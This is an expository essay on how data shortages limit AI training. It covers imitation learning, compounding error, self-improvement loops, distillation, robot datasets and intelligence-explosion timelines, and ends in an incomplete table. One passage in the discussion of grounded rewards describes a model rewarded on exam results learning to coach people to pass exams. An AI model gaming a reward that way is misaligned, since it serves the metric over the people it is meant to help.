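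Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, gave a planetary model extra training in estimating angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The model's forecasts improved, even though it did not use the estimates when forecasting. But better estimates of physical quantities did not always make long forecasts more reliable. The extra training also depended on people who already knew what stays constant, so the result is better evidence that builders' knowledge helps than that models make discoveries by learning to predict.

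### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers have built models close to the one in the Brahe example. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They measured how well the model predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its prediction error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise around the cutoff dates of its historical models.

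These tests mostly confirm that the models have no information from after their cutoff. They don't test whether the models can discover a law. Levine and colleagues propose a harder test of whether such models can arrive at inventions and discoveries made after their cutoff. Their closest result so far concerns programming, which didn't exist in its modern form in 1930. Given a few examples of Python code, their models wrote some correct programs, all of them one-liners or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

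Performance on this task improves slowly as models grow, and talkie is small by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what a larger model could do. Its successes will also be hard to interpret, because some later documents got past the filter, and talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If it proposed a theory from 1935, its developers would first have to rule out that the theory was in its training data.

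## The view that practice and machine-made data can replace human examples

Some researchers think models that imitate people are held back mainly because they can't test their ideas. A model that has read only books from before 1931, for example, can't run an experiment. These researchers agree that a model trained to copy people will level off near human ability, but they see copying as only the first stage of training. After that, they think, a model can learn from its own attempts or from data that AI systems make, and human examples matter less and less.

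### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitation can make a model competent at many tasks but probably can't, by itself, make it superhuman at many important ones. David Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that is good enough to improve a strong model. They add that human data can't contain theorems and breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. That is true, but a model might still discover something new by finding a pattern in old data that people missed, as in the Brahe example.

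Their best example is AlphaProof, a program that writes proofs in a formal language so that software can check them. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by practising with the checker, so people supplied only about one proof in a thousand. It became the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Going beyond human knowledge in this way takes exploration and ground-truth feedback. The model has to try things that no demonstrator did, and it needs a test other than human opinion to separate the attempts that worked from those that failed.

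Silver and Sutton therefore object to rewards based on an expert's judgment of an action before its results are known. If a cook rates cake recipes by reading them, a model trained on those ratings can't learn to prefer a good recipe that the cook expects to be bad. It can learn this if people bake the cakes and report how they taste. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward, and their other examples include exam results, sales, energy use and resting heart rate. A user could set a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network would choose which signals to reward, then adjust its choice based on how satisfied the user was.

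This is the least convincing part of Silver and Sutton's essay. Rewarding a model for exam results encourages it to teach Spanish, but also to teach people how to pass Spanish exams. Many of the signals are also slow. A computer can check 100 million proofs, but baking 100 million cakes is impractical. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier programs mastered games and simulators with precise rewards but did not progress to open-ended problems. They expect this to change soon because AI agents can now operate computers and act in the world through them. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company built on this idea, which has reportedly raised about a billion dollars.

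They also argue that any fixed procedure for generating data will soon fall behind the model it trains. For example, once a model can solve every integration problem that a program can generate, training on more of them won't improve it. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves along with the model.

### Thinking longer, then learning to answer at once

Another way to make data that keeps improving is to train a model on its own slower, more careful work. This method, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats two steps:

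1. Amplification: the model uses more computing power on each question, for example by thinking for longer or comparing many attempts, and gives a better answer than it would have given at once.
2. Distillation: developers train the model to give the better answer at once.

The improved model then goes through amplification again.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned this way, as Christiano (2017) explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Its network takes a board position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of search, following promising moves forward and using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The search usually finds a better move than the one the network rated likeliest, so training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search chose. As the network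 improves, the same 1,600 steps find even better moves. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for months, according to Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord thinks language models might be able to improve their general intelligence by a similar process.

Paul Christiano himself was interested in the method for safety reasons. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei wanted to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. A person would break a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model would answer those, and the next model would learn to give the combined answer directly.

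OpenAI notes that AlphaGo Zero gets its training signal from the game, because somebody always wins, while Christiano's method has to build its signal out of answers to easier questions. Even if both players move at random, a game of Go ends with a correct result. Christiano agreed in the comments on his post that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than his general method and more likely to be stable.

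### What has to hold for the gains to continue

The loop keeps working only if extra computation produces better answers than the latest model's first guesses, training preserves most of that improvement, and something stops mistakes from building up.

Suppose amplification means asking a model a yes-or-no question three times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Over four rounds of voting and perfect retraining, a p of 60% rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and then 90%, but a p of 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20% and then 10%. Voting only makes the model more likely to give whichever answer was already more likely. If that is the right answer on 70% of questions, the model's overall score will level off at 70%.

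Real models also level off when they have no outside check. Qi, Baby and colleagues tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model wrote solutions, judged them under different instructions, and was then trained to favour those it had judged correct. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, started at 31.0% accuracy and reached 40.7% after one round and 44.1% after three. Training that used the true answers reached about 53%. The gap was widest on the hardest puzzles, which have six to eight people. Three rounds of self-training raised accuracy on these from 10.3% to 19.7%, while one round of self-training followed by one with true answers raised it to 30.2%.

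A larger model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, did much better. It revised its solutions in response to its own criticism and reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true answers. So a model can sometimes improve nearly as much without an outside check as with one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states the general condition that a model must be better at judging answers than at producing them. The smallest version of Gemma, which started at 7.8%, gained less than one percentage point.

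In *LoOPSD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) amplified a model by running some of its layers, the successive stages of its computation, twice. They tried repeating different blocks of layers, picked the best block using a small number of questions with known answers, and trained the ordinary model to match the amplified model's predictions. They then did the same with the improved model, searching for a new block each time, for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if no block helped.

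With 400 tokens to think in, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.3% to 78.1% on school maths problems in the first round, but only reached 79.6% by the end. Later rounds mattered more on some tasks, such as a set of logic problems where the same model made no progress in the first round but eventually improved from 42.5% to 56.2%. Much of the gain in maths may have come from learning to fit its reasoning into 400 tokens. A rival method, which has no repeated layers and trains a model to match the predictions it makes when told to be concise, reached 76.7%.

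*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, says that early versions of the loop worked for maths and coding problems because these have clear answers. In the scenario, models become good enough at judging less clear-cut work in early 2027, and the loop then spreads to many other tasks. This is a forecast, but it is right that models would have to get better at judging such work for the loop to spread.

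### Davidson's answer to missing data

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, applies these ideas to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay its start, because there is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that shows good judgement about which experiments to run. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion once it had begun.

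Davidson also answers Reed's objection that the data for most jobs doesn't exist, arguing that learning algorithms transfer well between domains even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, yet people use them for string theory. He therefore expects automated researchers to use tasks they can run inside a data centre to find an algorithm that learns from few examples. They could develop it on coding and maths, then test it on World of Warcraft or specialist accounting software before trying it on other work. With such an algorithm, 1,000 people in each job could supply about 300 years of experience by recording themselves for four months.

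Davidson's examples support his claim about algorithms, but AlphaZero still had to play a great deal of Go to learn the game. The examples therefore don't answer Reed in cases where the data is missing. Those 300 years of recordings, for example, wouldn't include one complete five-year project. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars followed a similar path to AlphaZero but took decades instead of hours, because safety limits how quickly a car can practise.

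Companies might also refuse to hand over their data. Davidson thinks most would eventually agree, either for a high price or in exchange for an AI that only they can use. But he gives an example in which a company earns more by refusing. Three sandwich companies would earn $9 a year between them if they all sold their data, so at least one would get $3 or less. If that company refused while the others sold, it could earn $4.

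### Data better than any person can supply

So far, developers have improved training data by bringing it closer to the best that humans can produce. They filter out text far below that level, and OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its training data. Both methods rely on skill that people already have or have already put into their work. Davidson argues that AI systems will have to create any better data themselves, by thinking for a long time about each example or by designing tasks that teach models to write better software than any that exists.

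He doesn't expect progress to stop at the ceiling, because human experts already build training environments for tasks they can't do themselves, as the teacher does with her integration problems. A successful attempt at one of those tasks is better than any demonstration the experts could record. But he expects data quality to become harder to improve.

Davidson points out that data in many fields has already been approaching the ceiling, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But he also suspects that the difficulty arrives fairly suddenly, when developers have to switch from extracting data to constructing it. If so, smooth progress below the ceiling is weak evidence about what happens above it.

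The other problem is what he calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. No such material will exist for whatever automated researchers invent to replace it. The automated researchers could write papers about the new technique, but language models learn from roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, so a few papers wouldn't be enough. They would have to write a large and varied set of examples, or make models learn more efficiently.

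Davidson's summary implies that every new paradigm brings this problem, but the body of his article suggests that AI companies can solve it once, after which models can master new ideas without a human corpus. Progress could accelerate in either case, but the delays would differ.

### How a penalty adds up

Suppose the first step of an intelligence explosion takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 12/(1 − 0.5) = 24 months. The table shows how these times change, in months, when a lack of human data multiplies the length of each step.

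| Penalty | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 |
| ×1.5 on step 1 only | 18 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 30 |
| ×1.5 on every step | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 36 |
| ×1.5, ×2.25, ×3.4, … | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 72 |
| ×2, ×4, ×8, … | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | No limit |

A constant 50% penalty adds a year, but each step still takes half as long as the last. In Davidson's similar example, steps of four months and one month become six months and one and a half months. But if the penalty doubles at every step, it exactly cancels the acceleration.

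If each step would otherwise take a fraction s as long as the previous one, and the penalty grows by a factor g per step, then each step takes s × g times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if s × g is less than 1. With s = 0.5, progress still accelerates if the penalty grows by less than 100% per step. With s = 0.9, growth of about 11% per step is enough to end the acceleration.

Nobody has a good estimate of s. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Davidson himself says that some improvements work better when models train on more computing power and data, and that this alone could plausibly block an explosion. He counts this effect as a shortage of computing power, so it doesn't change his conclusion about data, but it could leave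 much less room for a growing penalty.

### Will the penalty stay constant?

Davidson expects a roughly constant penalty because no step above the ceiling can draw on the stock of high-quality human data. This makes each step harder, but he sees no reason for it to affect later steps more than earlier ones. He also considers a model in which data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past trends would then already include some of the difficulty, and progress could speed up after passing the ceiling. He leans against this model because he thinks extracting data and constructing it are quite different activities.

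But the penalty also depends on how much computation it takes to replace human data. Suppose an AI needs ten hours of thinking to construct an example good enough for one step. After training on such examples, the new model can produce work of that quality at once, but it might need 20 hours to produce something better. Neither step uses human data, but the second would take twice as much thinking per example. The loop that Fan and colleagues built ran into a version of this problem whenever the search could no longer find a better teacher. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly reports that extra thinking brings diminishing returns and that performance eventually levels off. During a software explosion, the number of chips is roughly fixed, so longer thinking would leave less computing power for experiments.

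Checking could also come to require more resources. A proof checker works as well on a superhuman proof as on a student's, so the penalty might not grow in mathematics. Automated AI researchers can check an idea by training a model with it, but some ideas show a benefit only in large training runs.

On the other hand, better AI systems should be better at constructing data, and they can switch to a new method when the old one stops working. Fan and colleagues and Qi and colleagues tested particular methods on fairly small models, so the plateaus they found are weak evidence about what happens when AI systems keep inventing new methods. A penalty that rises and then levels off can't stop the acceleration permanently. For example, if old human data loses relevance gradually, the multiplier might climb from 1.2 to 1.5 over several steps and stay there. Later steps would then shrink at the original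 rate.

So Davidson's argument makes a constant penalty plausible where checking is easy, but it doesn't rule out a growing one elsewhere. AI research contains both kinds of work. One reader of his article suggested that researchers must keep updating their judgement about which experiments to run as the field changes, and that this requires learning from few examples. An explosion might therefore be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, which Davidson expects only late in the explosion. In a footnote, Davidson answers a similar objection by saying that people would at first keep doing the parts of the work that have little data. He thinks AI systems could manage those parts without people by checking constantly and thinking for a very long time, though the parts would be "a major drag".

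## How gaps and errors in the data limit what a model can do

During a long task, a model acts on the results of its own earlier actions, so one mistake can lead to a situation that its demonstrations never showed, where the model is more likely to make another. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1980s, and it is the best-understood way that a gap in the data limits a model trained on demonstrations.

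### Compounding error

Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of careful drivers who stay in the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge, it has no example of steering back, because none of the recordings show a car near the edge. Its next action is then likely to be worse. Researchers call this build-up of mistakes compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how much worse than the expert an imitator can do. Let ε be the chance that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in situations in the expert's recordings, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For the same ε, doubling the length of the task quadruples this limit.

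An imitator with a 1% chance of error per step makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step on average in a 100-step task if it recovers at once from every error. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is bad too. The chance that it has made an error by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 37 bad steps over the task. The quadratic growth is easier to see in shorter tasks. For an imitator that never recovers, doubling the task from 10 to 20 steps raises the average from 0.53 bad steps to 1.97, nearly four times as many.

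Both imitators match the expert on 99% of recorded situations, so a developer who tests them only on recordings can't tell them apart.

T²ε is a worst case, and in many tasks mistakes do less damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound that depends on how easy it is to recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The imitator's extra cost is then at most uTε, provided that ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If the expert needs about five steps to get back on course, u is about 5, and the imitator in the example has about 5 bad steps. If the first mistake takes the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

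### Showing the learner how to recover

Ross and colleagues also designed a way to collect the missing examples, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. An expert performs the task, and a model trains on the recordings.
2. The model performs the task itself, and software records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
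4. Developers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new model on all of them, and return to step 2.

In the driving example, the second round would include cars near the edge of the lane, each labelled with a turn back towards the middle. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the models has an extra cost that grows in line with uTε instead of T²ε. In their tests, the method beat earlier ones on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

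Using a program as the expert avoids DAgger's main practical problem. With a human expert, someone has to stay available throughout training to label the situations the model gets into, and the partly trained model has to drive the car.

### Why text is easier to imitate than movement

The T²ε result assumes a fixed error rate, but Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that longer demonstrations can lower it. A recording of a T-step task contains T examples. If the same network chooses the action at every step, n recordings can reduce its error rate to roughly C/(nT), where C depends on how complicated the expert's behaviour might be. The chance of at least one mistake during the task is at most T times the error rate, or about C/n, which doesn't depend on T. A developer would then need no more recordings of a 1,000-step task than of a 100-step task to get the same chance of finishing without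 a mistake.

This result relies on log loss, the loss used to train language models, and assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues found that if no setting does, which is presumably the usual case for a model of human writing, errors can again grow with the length of the text.

Robots have a further problem because their actions are continuous. A language model can choose exactly the same token as the expert, but a robot that turns a joint by 30.1 degrees instead of 30 has departed from the demonstration. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the imitator's error during the task can exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that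 small disturbances die away without correction.

The proof uses two machines that the recordings don't distinguish. Each machine has an expert who keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. An imitator could avoid trouble on both by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be copying the expert. If it does copy the expert, it destabilises one of the machines, and small errors grow. The same thing happened in a simulation designed to be difficult, where doing nothing eventually worked better than any policy learned from demonstrations.

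The result covers every algorithm that learns only from expert recordings, including reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset, as long as the algorithm produces a smooth and fairly simple policy. Simchowitz and colleagues found that two common practices in robotics help to get around it: diffusion models, which build an action by gradually removing random noise, and action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time. They also proved that ordinary behavioural cloning works well if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough across nearby situations. But if the machine might be unstable, no algorithm that learns from expert recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error.

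The follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), therefore examines remedies that change how robots commit to actions and how experts collect data. Like DAgger, exploratory collection adds situations that a flawless demonstration would leave out.

### Demonstrators of mixed skill

Demonstrations can also contain the demonstrators' mistakes. An influential early test was robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues described in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). For each of several tasks, they collected 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator and a total of 300 from six operators of widely varying skill.

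One task was to fit a square nut onto a peg. A simple imitator succeeded on 79% of attempts after training on the skilled operator's data, but only 53% after training on the mixed set, which was 50% larger. The success rate of an imitator that could remember its recent observations fell from 84% to 78%, so memory prevented most of the drop. Cutting the datasets to a fifth of their size did little harm on the easiest tasks and much more on the harder ones.

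### From hundreds of demonstrations to a million hours

Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no stock of robot recordings is comparable to the text on the internet. The traditional way to make these recordings is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while software records its joints and camera images. Every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful.

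Companies now get most of their data by recording people instead of robots. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings, and the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week in November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that the company had more than half a million hours by April 2026 and recorded its pre-training data with cheap devices worn by people. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on 100,000 hours from handheld devices, then on a mix that included 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes. Dyna Robotics (2026) used over a million hours of first-person video. O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has a collection of the same size and published a tenth of it in November.

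Recording people creates a different gap. O'Shei notes that video of a hand doesn't show the forces involved, what the hand feels, or what a particular robot's wrist and gripper can do. NVIDIA's recordings also track the head and hands, which makes it easier to convert a person's movements into a robot's. A small amount of robot data can supply much of the information that is still missing. GEN-1's pre-training included no robot data, and the model then needed about an hour of robot data for each task.

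The table shows how often Generalist's models succeeded at three tasks.

| Task | GEN-0 without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns compare versions of the same model, so pre-training accounts for the increase from 19% to 64%. The rest of the improvement has several possible causes, because GEN-1 had more data, more computing power, better algorithms and some reinforcement learning. Generalist adds that some tasks it tried don't reach 99%.

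### What a robot can do without a demonstration

Broad data also reduces how much data a model needs to learn a new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short, simple tasks after the model had seen one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Ten training steps on five minutes of data raised this to 83%. In another test, the model trained on a few minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When its developers gave it a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. They searched nearly 1.9 million scenes in the pre-training data and found nothing that closely resembled this behavior.

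Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a similar result on a larger scale. The company had recordings of one robot folding laundry but none of a second, much larger robot doing it. Its model could still fold shirts with the second robot, although the larger arms required quite different movements. The model succeeded as often as experienced human operators did when they first tried the task on that robot.

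The model did less well with an air fryer. When told to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. When the developers later searched the training data, the closest recordings they found were two of their own, in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some from DROID, a public dataset of robot recordings. The model had probably also learned about air fryers from the web.

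These results count against Reed's argument that no algorithm can make up for data that doesn't exist, because the model had no data for the exact task but combined data for the task's parts. They matter less for his main examples, such as closing an investment round, where even data for the parts may be missing. Recordings of the task itself still help. Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, worked with Physical Intelligence to add its data to pre-training, which reduced missed grasps by 42% and the number of times a person had to step in by 50%.

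Generalist found that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is thin. The best and worst of eight pre-training datasets differed by about 5% in prediction error on dexterity tasks, and Generalist doesn't give the datasets' sizes.

Physical Intelligence has a more convincing solution to the problem of mixed-quality demonstrations that robomimic exposed. A model trained by ordinary imitation copies the whole range of its demonstrators' performance. Physical Intelligence labels each recording with its speed and quality, so the model learns to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, and users can then ask for a fast, high-quality attempt. The model can therefore learn about objects and movements from clumsy recordings without copying their flaws.

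### When robots learn from their own attempts

Demonstrations alone can fairly easily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but making it reliable is much harder, according to Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025). The company attributes this difficulty to compounding error and uses a method called Recap to reduce it.

After training on demonstrations, the robot attempts the task while an operator watches. When it makes a serious mistake, the operator takes control and shows it how to recover. This is close to DAgger, since the corrections cover situations the robot actually gets into. But operators don't always step in at the right moment, and their corrections aren't perfect, so the robot also learns from attempts it makes alone.

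A second model is used to judge each action by predicting how many steps remain until the task is finished. An action counts as good if it brings the end closer and bad otherwise. If a robot picks up part of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and later fails to insert it, the predicted number of steps should rise at the bad grasp, so training can correct the grasp instead of the insertion. The robot trains on both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and its operators then ask for good ones.

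For espresso making, adding the robot's own experience more than doubled both the success rate and the number of drinks per hour. The robot made drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night. On some of the hardest tasks, failures fell by half or more. These gains come from both the operators' corrections and the robot's unaided practice, so they don't show how much practice adds by itself.

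Physical Intelligence later used recordings from this practice to train π0.7, which matched the specialist models on laundry, espresso and boxes. This was a form of distillation, since a robot's successes became demonstrations for another model.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

Early attempts at distillation between language models were much less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT's answers to users. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning that the data didn't heavily cover, the training closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT.

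The models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned to write confident, well-organised answers without getting more of them right. This makes sense because every answer in the data shows ChatGPT's style, while any particular fact might appear in one answer or none. Adding more data of the same kind barely helped, but starting from a larger model did help.

Gudibande and colleagues also trained models on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote to resemble a factual benchmark. Scores on that benchmark rose, although training on general conversations had lowered them. Imitating ChatGPT could therefore improve a model on tasks the data covered, but Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take an unwieldy amount of data or a better starting model.

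### Copying how a model reasons

Less than two years later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a very different result. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of which included written reasoning from its R1 model. The smaller models received no reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% and the 32-billion-parameter version 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, that model scored 47.0%.

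Broader coverage is probably not the whole explanation for the improvement with 800,000 examples, because Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues got much of the same effect with 1,000 in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They chose difficult, varied questions and collected reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training on these examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 candidate examples gave 53.3%, one more correct answer on a 30-question test, while 1,000 examples picked at random gave only 36.7%. Even at 10,000 tokens each, 1,000 examples would come to 10 million tokens, well within the range that had failed in 2023.

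So neither the amount of data nor the number of topics explains most of the difference. One reason for it is that s1 started from a better model, one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with about 1 trillion for the largest model in the 2023 study. The Qwen model may already have had most of the knowledge s1 needed for these problems.

The demonstrations also began to show how work gets done. ChatGPT's answers mostly showed finished work, like the Excel models in Forethought's example. Reasoning traces include the steps, the mistakes, and how the model noticed and corrected them, much like the recordings of a car steering back from the edge of the lane. Learning to check a calculation or abandon a bad approach helps with thousands of questions, while learning a fact helps with only a few. Since the starting models and the demonstrations changed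 together, these results can't show how much each contributed.

The later results are also consistent with the 2023 finding that imitation mainly improves what the data covers, because AIME tests the same kind of reasoning that the new data demonstrates. Copying R1's method for solving equations doesn't teach a model more history.

Distillation can suffer from compounding error too. A student trained only on its teacher's solutions gets no examples of how the teacher would continue from the student's own mistakes. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a remedy that is essentially DAgger with a program as the expert. The student writes its own solutions, the teacher computes its own probabilities for every token in them, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After ordinary distillation, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. This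 method raised its score to 74.4%, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised it to 67.6% and used about ten times as much computing time.

A teacher model can label millions of a student model's mistakes, which no human expert could do. But the method needs the probabilities the teacher assigns to text the student wrote, and a company that copies a rival's model through its public interface usually can't get them.

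## How much more data complex patterns need

A thousand worked solutions were enough to make one language model much better at competition mathematics, while robot developers have collected more than a million hours of recordings. People often explain such differences by saying that complex patterns need more data. The amount of data a model needs grows at very different rates depending on what makes the pattern complex. A pattern can be rare, like the birthplace of a minor poet. It can have many parts, like the birthplace of the poet's teacher's rival. Or it can depend on many variables at once, like the result of an election.

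### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared how often models answered trivia questions correctly with how many training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points with a thousand times as many documents.

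Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every relevant document for a sample of the questions from the training data, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but little on the others, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the frequency of a fact in the training data itself affects accuracy.

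Collecting more web text is an inefficient remedy, because different collections contain mostly the same facts in similar proportions. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well from memory. Giving the model a relevant document to read worked much better. Today's models can search the web for facts such as a person's birthplace, but skills are harder to look up.

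A newer experiment suggests that models also need training text that combines facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models could answer 97% of questions like "When was Thierry born?" but only about 1% of questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", even when they could identify the friend. Adding text that combined two facts about some of the people raised accuracy on such questions to as much as 76% for those people, but accuracy stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. These models had at most 774 million parameters and had to answer without writing anything down first, which matters a great deal.

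### Learning skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extend the idea of frequency from facts to skills. They suggest that a model's ability consists of many separate pieces, such as a fact or a method of adding numbers, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some pieces help with a large share of the training text and others with very little. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each piece, it will learn the common ones first.

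Suppose the share of examples that use skill number k is proportional to k^−1.5. Skill 1 comes up in about 38% of examples, skill 100 in about 0.04%, and skill 10,000 in about 0.00004%. If the model needs 1,000 examples of each skill, it will learn skill 100 after about 2.6 million training examples. It will learn skill 10,000 after about 2.6 billion, so learning a hundred times as many skills takes a thousand times as much data.

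In general, the data needed to learn n skills is proportional to n^1.5, so learning twice as many takes 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much data. The loss falls even more slowly, because each new skill helps with fewer examples than the last. The remaining loss, the part a model with every skill would avoid, is proportional to n^−0.5. Halving it takes four times as many skills, and therefore 4^1.5 = 8 times as much data.

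Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a similar rule. The network learned each task fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but its average loss fell smoothly. This may explain how a model can suddenly gain an ability while its overall loss falls steadily.

In real language models, however, predictions of most tokens improve at several different scales, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as several skills contributing to each prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training, so the theory may exaggerate how fast data needs grow. The theory also assumes that every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, which is unlikely for skills with many parts.

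### Questions that chain facts together

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how the amount of data needed grows with the number of parts in a pattern. They invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained a small GPT-2-style model on all the individual facts and on some questions that chain facts together, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Each link in the chain is called a hop. The model had to give the answer as its next token. The table shows how many training questions the model needed to get more than 80% of new questions right.

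| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
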